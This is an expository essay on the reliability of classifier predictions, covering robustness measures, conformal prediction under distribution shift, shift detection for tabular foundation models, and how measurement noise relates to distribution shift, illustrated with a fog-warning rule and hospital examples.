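If robustness is a good guide to reliability, a classifier should be right more often on its more robust predictions. Detavernier and De Bock first tested this in 2025 on artificial data with three classes and four features. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on 25, 50 or 100 cases, drawn either from the test distribution or from a mixture in which another random distribution made up 20% or 40%. They then ranked 1,000 test predictions and measured accuracy on the highest-ranked share.

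For comparison, they ranked the predictions by uncertainty. The simplest uncertainty measure is one minus the conditional probability of the predicted class. Others combine the probabilities from ten versions of the classifier, each trained on a random resample of the training data. With 100 training cases and no shift, the robustness and uncertainty rankings did about equally well. As the training sets shrank and the shift grew, the uncertainty rankings got worse, while the robustness rankings got much worse only in the most extreme case.

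Results on real data were more mixed. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, compared two robustness measures with six uncertainty measures on 14 datasets. They rejected the lowest-ranked predictions first and averaged the accuracy of the rest over all rejection rates. The local measure scored best on six datasets with naive Bayes and on seven with generative forests. When they cut the naive Bayes training sets to 50 cases and corrupted each feature value in those sets with 20% probability, the local measure scored best on nine.

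No single uncertainty measure did as well, but one or another of them did best on the remaining eight datasets in the ordinary naive Bayes test and on four in the harder one. A developer would have to know in advance which to use. The shift in the harder test was also artificial, with random errors in the training features but not in the test features, so the test is weak evidence about new hospitals or countries.

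The global measure, Δ/(1 + Δ), was not competitive. On a dataset of heart scans it scored 0.57, while the best uncertainty measure scored 0.95. One possible reason is that the global measure depends on how common an input is, which spoils the ranking if a classifier does well on unusual inputs.

Detavernier and De Bock also combined the rankings, using the training data to choose the weight of each. For naive Bayes, combining uncertainty with the global measure beat using either alone on eight datasets, even though the global measure was poor by itself. Combining uncertainty with the local measure did so on only four. With generative forests, the chosen weight was usually 0 or 1, so the combination reproduced one of the two rankings.

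The new kinds of change made little difference. Across 11 datasets without added shift, the average scores for naive Bayes were 0.884 with chi-squared, 0.881 with contamination, 0.877 with total variation and 0.882 with the best uncertainty measure. Total variation came first with generative forests. The robustness measures have the practical advantage of needing only one trained classifier, while the uncertainty measures that came closest need ten more.

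These methods cover only a few types of model. In the experiments every feature had a limited set of values, and Detavernier and De Bock removed continuous features from the real datasets. They name image classification as a promising use, but that would require extending the local method to more complex models. The original fog rule is just a threshold. It has no learned distribution to perturb, so it has flip probabilities but no robustness value of this kind.

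### Sets of classes with a guaranteed average

Conformal prediction deals with unreliable predictions by giving a set of classes instead of one. It guarantees that the sets contain the right class at least, say, 90% of the time.

In the most common version, the developer sets aside some labelled cases for calibration and scores each one, for example as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right class. With 99 calibration cases, the threshold is the 90th-smallest score. If a new case comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. The prediction set therefore includes every class whose score would be at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85 and the model gives fog a probability of 70%, mist 20% and clear air 10%, the set contains fog and mist, since both have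 a probability of at least 15%.

The guarantee holds however bad the model is, although a bad model produces large sets. It requires the calibration and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It also applies only to average coverage across all cases. If 90% of hours are in the daytime, sets that contain the right class in 95% of daytime hours and 45% of night hours have the guaranteed coverage of 90%, but someone reading one set at night can't treat it as 90% certain. If the share of night hours rises to 60%, coverage drops to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 45% = 65%, even though the model and its coverage by day and by night haven't changed.

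Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, measured such losses on wildlife photographs and on ImageNet-C, and tried to repair them using 300 unlabelled images from the new population. Like importance weighting, their method gives some calibration cases more weight than others, but it doesn't estimate how much more common each kind of input has become. The right class of an unlabelled image is unknown, but the model gives every class a score, so the right class's score must lie between the lowest and the highest. These two extremes give an upper limit on the average loss of coverage, and the method chooses the weights that make this limit as small as possible.

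A second version replaces the extremes with two guesses. One draws a label from the model's own probabilities, as if they were correct, and the other draws a label completely at random. This no longer guarantees a valid limit, but it usually restored more coverage. With a target of 90%, its results were:

| Test images | Coverage before | Coverage after | Classes per set before | Classes per set after |
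|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | 79.6% | 88.2% | 24 | 46 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 78.7% | 94.8% | 2.7 | 29 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 58.7% | 93.5% | 3.3 | 123 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 29.8% | 84.0% | 3.3 | 266 |

At severity 5, a set of 266 classes out of 1,000 has little practical value, but a user who sees it will no longer think the model has narrowed the answer down to three. Even with a threshold based on labelled images of the same kind, the sets would need an average of 339 classes to reach 90%, so the method isn't the main cause of their size. At severity 1 the correction made the sets larger than necessary, since 11 classes would have been enough. Correia and Louizos warn that the correction can make coverage worse when there is little or no shift, and advise checking for a shift first.

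Ordinary importance weights, estimated from the same unlabelled images, raised coverage at severity 5 only to 48.2%. Another method, which enlarges the sets when the model's probabilities are spread over many classes, reached 86.1%, but its coverage fell to 31.2% when Correia and Louizos also changed the class frequencies. Their own method stayed at about 84%.

### Which models lose their coverage

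The same event can sharply reduce one model's coverage and barely affect another's. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight classification tasks from one supply-chain database, such as predicting the payment terms of an order. Lee trained the models on records from before February 2020, calibrated the prediction sets on records from February to July, and tested them on later records. All eight tasks covered the same stage of the COVID-19 pandemic, but their loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points.

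Three standard methods for detecting shift flagged every task, but the strength of their signals was almost unrelated to how much coverage fell. A model's reliance on a single feature was a better warning sign. Lee measured this reliance with SHAP, which divides a model's output into contributions from its features. In the payment model, one feature accounted for 54.2% of the total contribution, and coverage fell by 77.1 points. In the three models where the top feature accounted for less than 30%, coverage fell by 8.5 to 11.3 points. The rank correlation between reliance and loss of coverage was 0.83.

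Two of the worst-hit models depended mainly on the sales document number. Almost none of the later numbers appeared in the training data, so what the models had learned from earlier numbers was useless. The failing models' prediction sets got smaller, indicating no added uncertainty, even as coverage collapsed. Heavy reliance on one feature did little harm where the relevant features stayed stable. The model for sales offices got 42.6% of its total from one feature but lost only 0.1 points, probably because it also used the sales organization, whose values largely stayed the same.

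Lee found a similar correlation, 0.85, after adding eight datasets from other fields. But four of these had no real shift, so their coverage would have held however heavily the models relied on one feature, and they strengthen the correlation without testing the explanation. Lee's proposed warning level of 40% also came from the original eight tasks. The measure worked for gradient-boosted trees, models that add trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of earlier ones, but the correlations were only 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for neural networks.

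Retraining every quarter restored 18.9 points of coverage for shipping conditions but raised coverage for sales groups only from 0% to 2.2%. A method that keeps adjusting the threshold during use restored 71.8 points of coverage for sales groups, but did so by producing sets that contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible groups.

### Telling harmful shift from harmless shift

Lee's measure gives a warning before deployment. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) instead presents CALD, a method that looks for signs of failure in the unlabelled cases that arrive afterwards. CALD is for tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL, which developers train on millions of synthetic datasets. A user then gives the network a table of labelled cases along with the new cases, and it classifies them without further training.

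CALD takes a batch of 128 new cases and briefly retrains the last part of the network to stay correct on a fixed set of old labelled cases while contradicting its first predictions on the new batch. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these goals conflict, and the error on the labelled cases stays high. If the new cases lie in a different region, the network can change its predictions there without making more errors on the old cases, and the error falls. Nguyen and colleagues repeat the procedure on 50 batches of familiar data and raise an alarm if the error for the new batch is below the lowest 5% of those results. The network returns to its original state afterwards.

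They tested this on 14 datasets and counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which was true of seven. Averaged over the datasets in each group, the results for CALD and two simpler methods were:

| Method | Harmful batches flagged | Harmless batches passed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the distributions of old and new cases | 94% | 17% |
| The model's highest class probability | 95% | 45% |
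| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |

The improvement over checking the model's confidence is modest and depends on the network. With TabPFN, CALD flagged only 19% of the harmful batches of tumour images. It also raised an alarm for at least 92% of batches in a dataset of diabetes patients, although accuracy on that dataset had risen by 2.3 points.

Nguyen and colleagues explain why false alarms are hard to avoid. Under covariate shift, accuracy falls only if more of the new cases land where the model makes mistakes. If hours with a gap of 8 °C replace hours with a gap of 5 °C, the readings change, but a fog rule that is right at both gaps stays just as accurate. CALD's signal also responds to harmless shifts like this one.

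If the new batch comes from the old population, the chance of an alarm is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. This guarantee doesn't cover the results in the table, because Nguyen and colleagues used known shifted data to choose the speed of retraining. Their proof that the error falls under shift applies only to severe shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it. The method also excludes pure label shift and concept shift, so it can't be relied on to detect smoke that makes visibility poor at a familiar reading. An alarm applies to the whole batch and doesn't identify which of the 128 predictions are wrong.

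### Models that agree until the population changes

Two models can pass the same tests and still make different predictions for the same case. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) trained two linear models to infer air temperature from different but overlapping sets of sensors. The training data came from an earlier period and the test data from a later one, when the relation between sensors and temperature was likely to have changed. The two models had similar average squared errors in both periods. Their uncertainty estimates were about equally accurate, and adding random noise to the inputs increased their errors in much the same way. Yet the difference between their outputs varied systematically with the true temperature.

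For example, suppose one model computes 3a + 4b from two sensor readings, a and b, and another computes 5a. Independent noise with variance σ² in each reading adds 25σ² to both models' expected squared error, since 3² + 4² = 5² = 25. If b was always half of a during training, the models also gave identical outputs then, since 3a + 4(a/2) = 5a. But if the second sensor later stops responding and b stays at zero, the first model gives 3a while the second still gives 5a, a difference that testing with noisy inputs would not have revealed.

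Žliobaitė calls the missing property measurement stability. It means that models from equally acceptable versions of the same training process should agree on the same observation wherever the measured quantity keeps its meaning. The disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, or whether both are. The experiment covers one dataset and two regression models, for which Žliobaitė deliberately chose different sensors, so it shows that such disagreement can occur but not how often.

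Žliobaitė also argues that this property is independent of accuracy, which is slightly overstated. Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so if each is right 95% of the time in the new population, they disagree on at most 10% of cases. In those cases, comparing them can reveal doubtful predictions that neither classifier's flip probabilities would identify. The comparison needs no labels, and Žliobaitė recommends training several acceptable models to make it possible.

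## Does the distinction hold?

Scher and Trügler separate prediction stability from robustness to distribution shift on three grounds:

- Research on distribution shift asks how accurate a classifier is as a whole.
- Prediction stability concerns a single prediction.
- A classifier that generalizes well does not necessarily make stable predictions.

They write that it is impossible to separate their idea completely from generalization and distribution shift. They also say it differs from testing in the wild, but give no argument for this.

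Their description of shift research fits the benchmarks of the time. WILDS, for example, scores a classifier on a whole hospital, not on each patient. The description doesn't fit Detavernier and De Bock's later work, which calculates how far the population could change before a single prediction stopped being the best. That work combines distribution shift with single predictions, so a focus on single predictions can't be the only difference between stability and shift.

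Distribution shift also differs from measurement noise in that it changes the population rather than a single input. Scher and Trügler don't mention this difference in their premises, although their definition of stability depends on it.

### Four combinations

Freiesleben and Grote's scheme of targets and modifiers helps to keep the two differences apart. In its formal version, T is the target, D is the range of changes to the modifier, and α is the tolerance. If T_m is the value of the target when someone sets the modifier to m, the target is robust if

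d(T, T_m) ≤ α for every m in D,

where d measures how far the target has moved. Take the claim that the fog rule's accuracy will differ by no more than five points at any other Austrian airport. T is the accuracy, D is the set of Austrian airports, and α is five percentage points. For a claim about today's reading of 2.6 °C, T is the predicted class, and D might contain every error of up to 0.5 °C in the gap. The tolerance is zero because the class either changes or stays the same. This second claim is true, since only an error of more than 0.6 °C could change the class. If D included errors of up to 1 °C, it would be false.

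Freiesleben and Grote treat a model's performance in use and its individual predictions as separate targets. Either target can go with either kind of change, and researchers have developed measures for all four combinations:

| | The distribution changes | The input changes |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | Out-of-distribution accuracy, effective robustness, worst-group accuracy | Mean corruption error, average flip rate |
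| One prediction | Detavernier and De Bock's robustness measures | Flip probability, distance to the decision boundary |

Scher and Trügler contrast flip probability with overall accuracy under distribution shift. The two differ in both target and modifier, and each difference matters separately. A flip probability for one fog warning and an average flip rate for thousands of photographs both concern changed inputs, but only the flip probability helps someone decide whether to trust that warning. Detavernier and De Bock's measures also apply to one prediction, but they can't show whether a faulty thermometer would change it.

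Testing in the wild does not belong in the table because it is a way of collecting evidence. A tester could use data from real conditions to estimate any of the measures in the table.

Flip probability doesn't quite fit Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness, even though the table has a place for it. Under their definition, every change in the range counts equally, so a single failure makes the target non-robust. They use "uncertainty quantification" for methods that weight changes by likelihood, as flip probability does. With normally distributed noise, errors of any size are possible, so no prediction of the fog rule would be robust to all of them. A tester could get a yes-or-no answer by limiting D to a region that contains, say, 99% of the noise.

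Freiesleben and Grote also suggest that robustness is most useful for evaluating a whole model, and that uncertainty quantification may matter more for individual predictions. Scher and Trügler also separate these two questions, but they use "robustness" for the one about individual predictions.

Philosophers who study knowledge make a similar distinction between overall reliability and single judgments. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that a justified belief only needs to come from a process that is usually right, but knowledge also requires that the particular belief could not easily have been wrong. Suppose one company runs 80% of a city's buses. Blaming that company for every bus crash might be right 80% of the time, but the figure is not direct evidence of who caused a particular crash.

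This is a good reason to judge single predictions separately, but not to separate noise from distribution shift, because Vandenburgh uses the same condition on knowledge to explain why robustness to shift is valuable. The condition is also stricter than stability, since it requires a belief to be true in similar circumstances, and a stable prediction may be wrong in all of them.

### An argument from sampling

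Scher and Trügler could have defended their claim about testing in the wild by pointing out that the flip probability of a prediction depends on the classifier f, the recorded input x and the noise density q, but not on a test set. If the makers of the fog rule replaced their daytime test hours with a random sample of all hours, their estimate of the rule's accuracy might change a lot, but for noise of 0.5 °C, the flip probability at a reading of 2.6 °C would still be 0.115. Conversely, even a perfectly drawn test set with one reading per hour would not show whether a second reading of the same hour would have led to the same prediction.

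This argument works as long as the tester knows q. In practice someone has to estimate q from data, so how they collect it matters again. Suppose a manufacturer tests the instruments in a laboratory at a steady 20 °C and finds noise of 0.2 °C in the gap. Outdoors, with rain, wind and direct sun, the noise might be 0.5 °C. The laboratory figure would give a flip probability of 0.001 at 2.6 °C instead of 0.115.

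The airport could measure the noise in real use by installing a second set of instruments beside the first. If the errors in the two recorded gaps are independent and have the same variance σ², the difference between the gaps has a variance of 2σ². A standard deviation of 0.71 °C in the differences would imply noise of 0.5 °C in each gap. These readings would be in-the-wild data without fog labels. The comparison would miss errors that both sets share, such as a bias from standing in the same sunlight, because these cancel in the difference.

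Scher and Trügler recognize part of this problem. They note that the perturbations in use may differ from those modelled, and call this a distribution shift in the perturbations. So stability is a different quantity from accuracy on an in-the-wild test set, but a believable estimate of stability also needs data from real use.

### How each can change without the other

Suppose a hospital flags a possible infection in every patient with a temperature of at least 38.0 °C. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have an infection, and 160 of these have a fever. Another 40 patients have a fever for some other reason. The rule is right for the 160 infected patients with a fever and the 760 uninfected patients without one, so its accuracy is 92%. A new hospital treats mostly elderly people, who often have infections without a fever, so only 80 of its 200 infected patients reach 38.0 °C. With everything else unchanged,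 accuracy there is 84%. If both hospitals have exact thermometers, there is no noise, so every prediction has a stability of 100% at both hospitals even though accuracy is eight points lower at the second.

Now suppose that the first hospital has always used a coarse thermometer with a random error of 0.3 °C, both for the training and test data and for current patients from the same population. The recorded temperatures and the labels have the same joint distribution throughout, so there is no distribution shift. The test accuracy, say 88%, already includes the mistakes that the thermometer causes, so it remains a good estimate. But a patient with a reading of 38.1 °C still has a flip probability of 37%.

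Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) tested this point in simulations in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*. They built models that estimate a patient's risk from one or two measurements, then checked them on new simulated patients. When the measurements had the same random error in the original and new data, the models performed equally well on both, with an average AUC of 0.700 on each for models using one measurement. This noise had made the models less accurate from the start, but it caused no further loss in the new data.

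The coarse thermometer supports the premise that good generalization doesn't imply stable predictions, but very high accuracy does limit how unstable predictions can be on average. Suppose a nurse takes two readings of every patient with it, and the rule is 88% accurate on each set of readings. The two predictions for a patient can differ only if at least one is wrong, so they differ for at most 12% + 12% = 24% of patients. At 99.9% accuracy, the limit would be 0.2%, although predictions for a few patients near the threshold could still be very unstable.

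### When noise is itself a shift

If a tester adds noise to every input in a test set, the noisy data have a different joint distribution from the original data, which is by definition a distribution shift. The corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C are therefore both noisy inputs and a shifted test set.

The shift doesn't always show in the inputs alone. Suppose the ground is wet half the time, and an observer recording whether it is wet makes a mistake 10% of the time, both when it is wet and when it is dry. Half the records will still be "wet", so p(x) is the same as with perfect records. But a "wet" record is now weaker evidence that the ground is wet, and of anything correlated with wet ground, so p(y|x) has changed.

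The average flip probability limits how much accuracy such noise can cost. If every case keeps its true label, a prediction that doesn't flip is just as right or wrong as before. With two classes, every flip either creates an error or corrects one. Let N be the share of cases that become wrong and C the share that become right. Then the mean flip probability is F = N + C, and

A_clean − A_noisy = N − C ≤ F.

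The same reasoning shows that accuracy can't rise by more than F. With more than two classes, F also includes flips from one wrong class to another, which don't affect accuracy, so the limit still holds. A developer who has no labels but measures a mean flip probability of 3% can therefore conclude that this noise will change accuracy by at most three percentage points.

A small change in accuracy can hide many flipped predictions. Suppose a classifier with two classes gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. Noise then causes 60 new errors and corrects 50 old ones. The classifier now gets 890 cases right, a loss of one percentage point, but 110 predictions, or 11%, have flipped. Those flips might matter a great deal to the people affected, especially the 60 whose correct results became wrong.

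Accuracy before and after the noise limits how many predictions can have flipped. If 10% of predictions are wrong before the noise and 11% are wrong after it, between 1% and 21% have flipped. The two accuracy figures don't show where in that range the flip rate is, or which predictions are unstable.

The distinction depends on true labels staying fixed. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, describe three ways of judging the prediction for a changed input: comparing it with the prediction for the original input, with the true class of the original input, or with the true class of the changed input. They found that the three sometimes give significantly different results, even for the same classifier and the same changes.

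If the air really becomes drier and the gap widens from 1.9 to 2.5 °C, a perfect fog rule should stop warning of fog, and its change of prediction is correct. If the air stays the same and only a thermometer error widens the measured gap, the rule should still warn of fog, so the same change is an error.

For measurement noise, correctness should therefore be judged against the true class of the original case, which is conveniently already known. Testers usually have no labels for changed inputs, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out. A flip probability compares the new prediction with the old one instead of with a label, but Diochnos and colleagues note that a flip guarantees an error only if the original prediction was right and the true class has stayed the same.

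### When the instruments change

In the hospital with the coarse thermometer, noise caused no distribution shift because it was the same in training and in use. A change in the noise does cause one. Luijken and colleagues also simulated this, using the model

W = ψ + θX + ε,

where X is the more exact measurement, W is the one a clinic records, ψ is a constant offset, θ changes the scale, and ε is random error. They give the example of a blood glucose monitor that a clinic replaces with one from a different manufacturer. A difference in calibration between the two can shift every reading by a constant, although the patients are the same.

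When only the random error was larger in the new data, the average AUC of the models with one measurement fell from 0.745 to 0.655. The estimated risks also became too extreme. The median calibration slope was 0.38, so the logarithm of the true odds was 0.38 times what the model estimated. For example, an estimated risk of 90%, or odds of 9:1, would correspond to a true risk of about 70%.

When better instruments reduced the random error in the new data, the average AUC rose from 0.655 to 0.745, but the median slope was 3.1. A patient with an estimated risk of 60% would have an actual risk of about 78%. The model was fitted to noisier measurements, so it gave the more precise ones too little weight. A constant offset had almost no effect on the AUC because it moves every patient's score in the same direction. But it made the model overestimate risk, so a classifier that flags everyone above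 a fixed risk would have flagged too many people.

These were simulations, so they don't show how often instruments cause such losses in real hospitals. Still, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists differences in measurement, including those between scanners and laboratory kits from different manufacturers, among the reasons clinical models perform differently from place to place. If accuracy falls at a new hospital, the cause may be the equipment rather than the patients.

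Whether an error counts as noise or as a shift can also depend on who is using the readings. Suppose a factory makes instruments whose constant offsets vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, and each instrument also has random noise of 0.5 °C. For someone with a reading of 2.6 °C from an unknown instrument, the offset is part of the noise, so the total standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.58 °C and the flip probability is about 15%. But an airport that installs one of these instruments gets the same offset in every reading, so for that airport the offset is a shift.

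Laboratories usually try to remove such offsets before calculating probabilities. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) is a guide to deciding whether a measured item meets a requirement. It assumes that users have already corrected for all the significant systematic effects they recognize, so the remaining risk comes from effects that nobody has recognized.

Scher and Trügler complicate their distinction by listing data drift, a gradual change in the data over time, among the perturbations their method should cover. This makes sense for some kinds of drift. If a thermometer reads slightly higher every year, a tester can include this year's likely error in the noise density. But flip probabilities can't account for drift that leaves the recorded input unchanged, such as smoke from burning fields, which worsens visibility even when the gap stays the same.

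The same problem affects broader definitions. Žliobaitė describes robustness as m(x) ≈ m(x + δ), where m is the model and δ can be a perturbation of inputs, data or environments. This formula works for a thermometer error, but no value of δ represents the smoke, because x doesn't change.

### What the same reading means at two airports

Flip probability is calculated by adding noise to the recorded reading, whereas a real sensor adds noise to the true value. This difference creates the closest link between measurement noise and distribution shift.

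Statisticians distinguish two kinds of measurement error. Let X be the true value, W the recorded value and U a random error. In classical error, W = X + U, so recorded values scatter around the true value. Berkson error reverses this, with X = W + U, so true values scatter around the recorded one. *Does Timing Matter?* (Sherlock, Boon and colleagues, 2026) gives repeated blood pressure readings from one person as an example of classical error. Its example of Berkson error is a study that assigns every worker in a group the same asbestos exposure, based on years at a site, although the workers' true exposures vary around that figure. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* explains that recorded values vary more than true values in classical error and less in Berkson error.

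Both kinds of error can occur with fog. Readings from an ordinary thermometer have classical error. But if a whole valley relies on one weather station, the true gap in each village scatters around the station's figure, which is Berkson error. Adding noise to the recorded reading is then the right way to find the probability that a village is on the other side of the threshold. Adding noise may also be reasonable for Scher and Trügler's airport experiment, because the ERA5 data they used combine observations with a weather model to estimate the true conditions.

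For classical error, we also need to know which true values are common. Suppose a sensor with noise of 0.5 °C gives a reading of 2.6 °C. If all true gaps were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true gap is below 2.0 °C would be 0.115, the same as the flip probability. But if true gaps at a dry airport are normally distributed with a mean of 4.0 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, gaps of 3.3 °C are far more common than gaps of 1.9 °C. The sensor is then much more likely to have read a wide gap too low than a narrow gap too high.

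Bayes' theorem makes this exact. If the true gaps have mean μ and variance τ², and the noise has variance σ², then the true gap behind a reading w has a normal distribution with

mean = (τ²w + σ²μ) / (τ² + σ²) and variance = τ²σ² / (τ² + σ²).

At the dry airport, τ and σ are equal, so the mean is halfway between the reading and the local average, at 3.3 °C. The standard deviation is 0.35 °C. Since 2.0 °C is 3.7 standard deviations below the mean, the probability that the true gap is below 2.0 °C is 0.0001. At a damp airport where the average gap is 1.5 °C and everything else is the same, the mean is 2.05 °C and that probability is 0.44.

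A related question is whether a second reading of the same air would be below 2.0 °C. It has its own random error, so its distribution is wider:

| True gaps at the airport | Probability that the true gap is below 2.0 °C | Probability that a second reading is below 2.0 °C |
|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | 0.115 | 0.20 |
| Around 4.0 °C | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Around 1.5 °C | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The instrument, its noise, the reading and the rule are the same in every row, and only the population differs. Scher and Trügler's flip probability is 0.115 in all three cases, because it describes how noise around a given reading affects the rule's prediction. A pilot probably wants to know the probability that an exact instrument would have led to a different prediction, which the flip probability doesn't generally give.

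I chose these two airports to make the effect large.

 

Gaps at a real airport vary over many degrees, which makes the correction much smaller. With a mean of 4.0 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C, the probability that the true gap is below 2.0 °C is 0.098, which is close to 0.115. The correction depends on the size of the noise compared with the spread of true values, so the population has the most influence when noisy instruments measure something that varies little.

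Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, list changes in real-world situations and errors in measurement as separate sources of uncertainty. But both enter their formula for a prediction,

p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|ω) p(ω|x) dω,

where ω is the real situation behind the measurement x. In the fog example, ω is the true gap. The term p(ω|x) depends on the sensor's noise and also on how common each true gap is. *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* (2024) likewise warns that prediction can remain impossible even when the measurement error model is completely known.

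Single predictions and overall performance are different targets, but measurement specialists have long calculated the risks for both from one joint distribution of true and recorded values. OIML's guide uses Bayes' theorem to combine a measurement with earlier knowledge of the measured quantity. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) separates the specific risk of a wrong decision, given one item's reading, from the global risk, which doesn't depend on a particular reading. The specific risk for a reading of 2.6 °C is 0.44 at the damp airport and 0.0001 at the dry one. Over all readings, the recorded and true gaps are on different sides of 2.0 °C in 18% of hours at the damp airport and 0.2% at the dry one.

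Noise can turn covariate shift into concept shift. Suppose that at both airports, fog forms exactly when the true gap is below 2.0 °C. Moving from the dry airport to the damp one is then a pure covariate shift in the true gaps. But at a recorded gap of 2.6 °C, the probability of fog rises from 0.0001 to 0.44. For a classifier given only the recorded gaps, this change in p(y|x) is concept shift. Importance weighting would be valid on the true gaps but would fail on the recorded ones.

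Sensor noise also changes the best threshold, which is 2.0 °C at both airports when the sensors are exact. With noisy sensors, the best rule is to warn of fog when the true gap is more likely than not to be below 2.0 °C. At the damp airport, this means warning at any recorded gap below 2.5 °C, because the best estimate of the true gap is halfway between the recorded gap and the airport's average of 1.5 °C. At the dry airport, the best threshold is 0 °C. A learning algorithm with enough data from the dry airport would find that threshold and be right in more than 99.99% of hours there. The same threshold would be right in only 18% of hours at the damp airport, compared with 87% for the best threshold there.

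If the noise is known, the damp airport can correct this without collecting any fog labels. The average recorded gap equals the average true gap, and the variance of the true gaps is the variance of the recorded gaps minus the variance of the noise. Here the recorded gaps have a variance of 0.50 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, so the true gaps have a variance of 0.25. The airport can use these figures to calculate the new threshold of 2.5 °C. The correction assumes that true gaps are normally distributed and that fog still forms at the same true gap, so it would not work if there were also smoke in the air.
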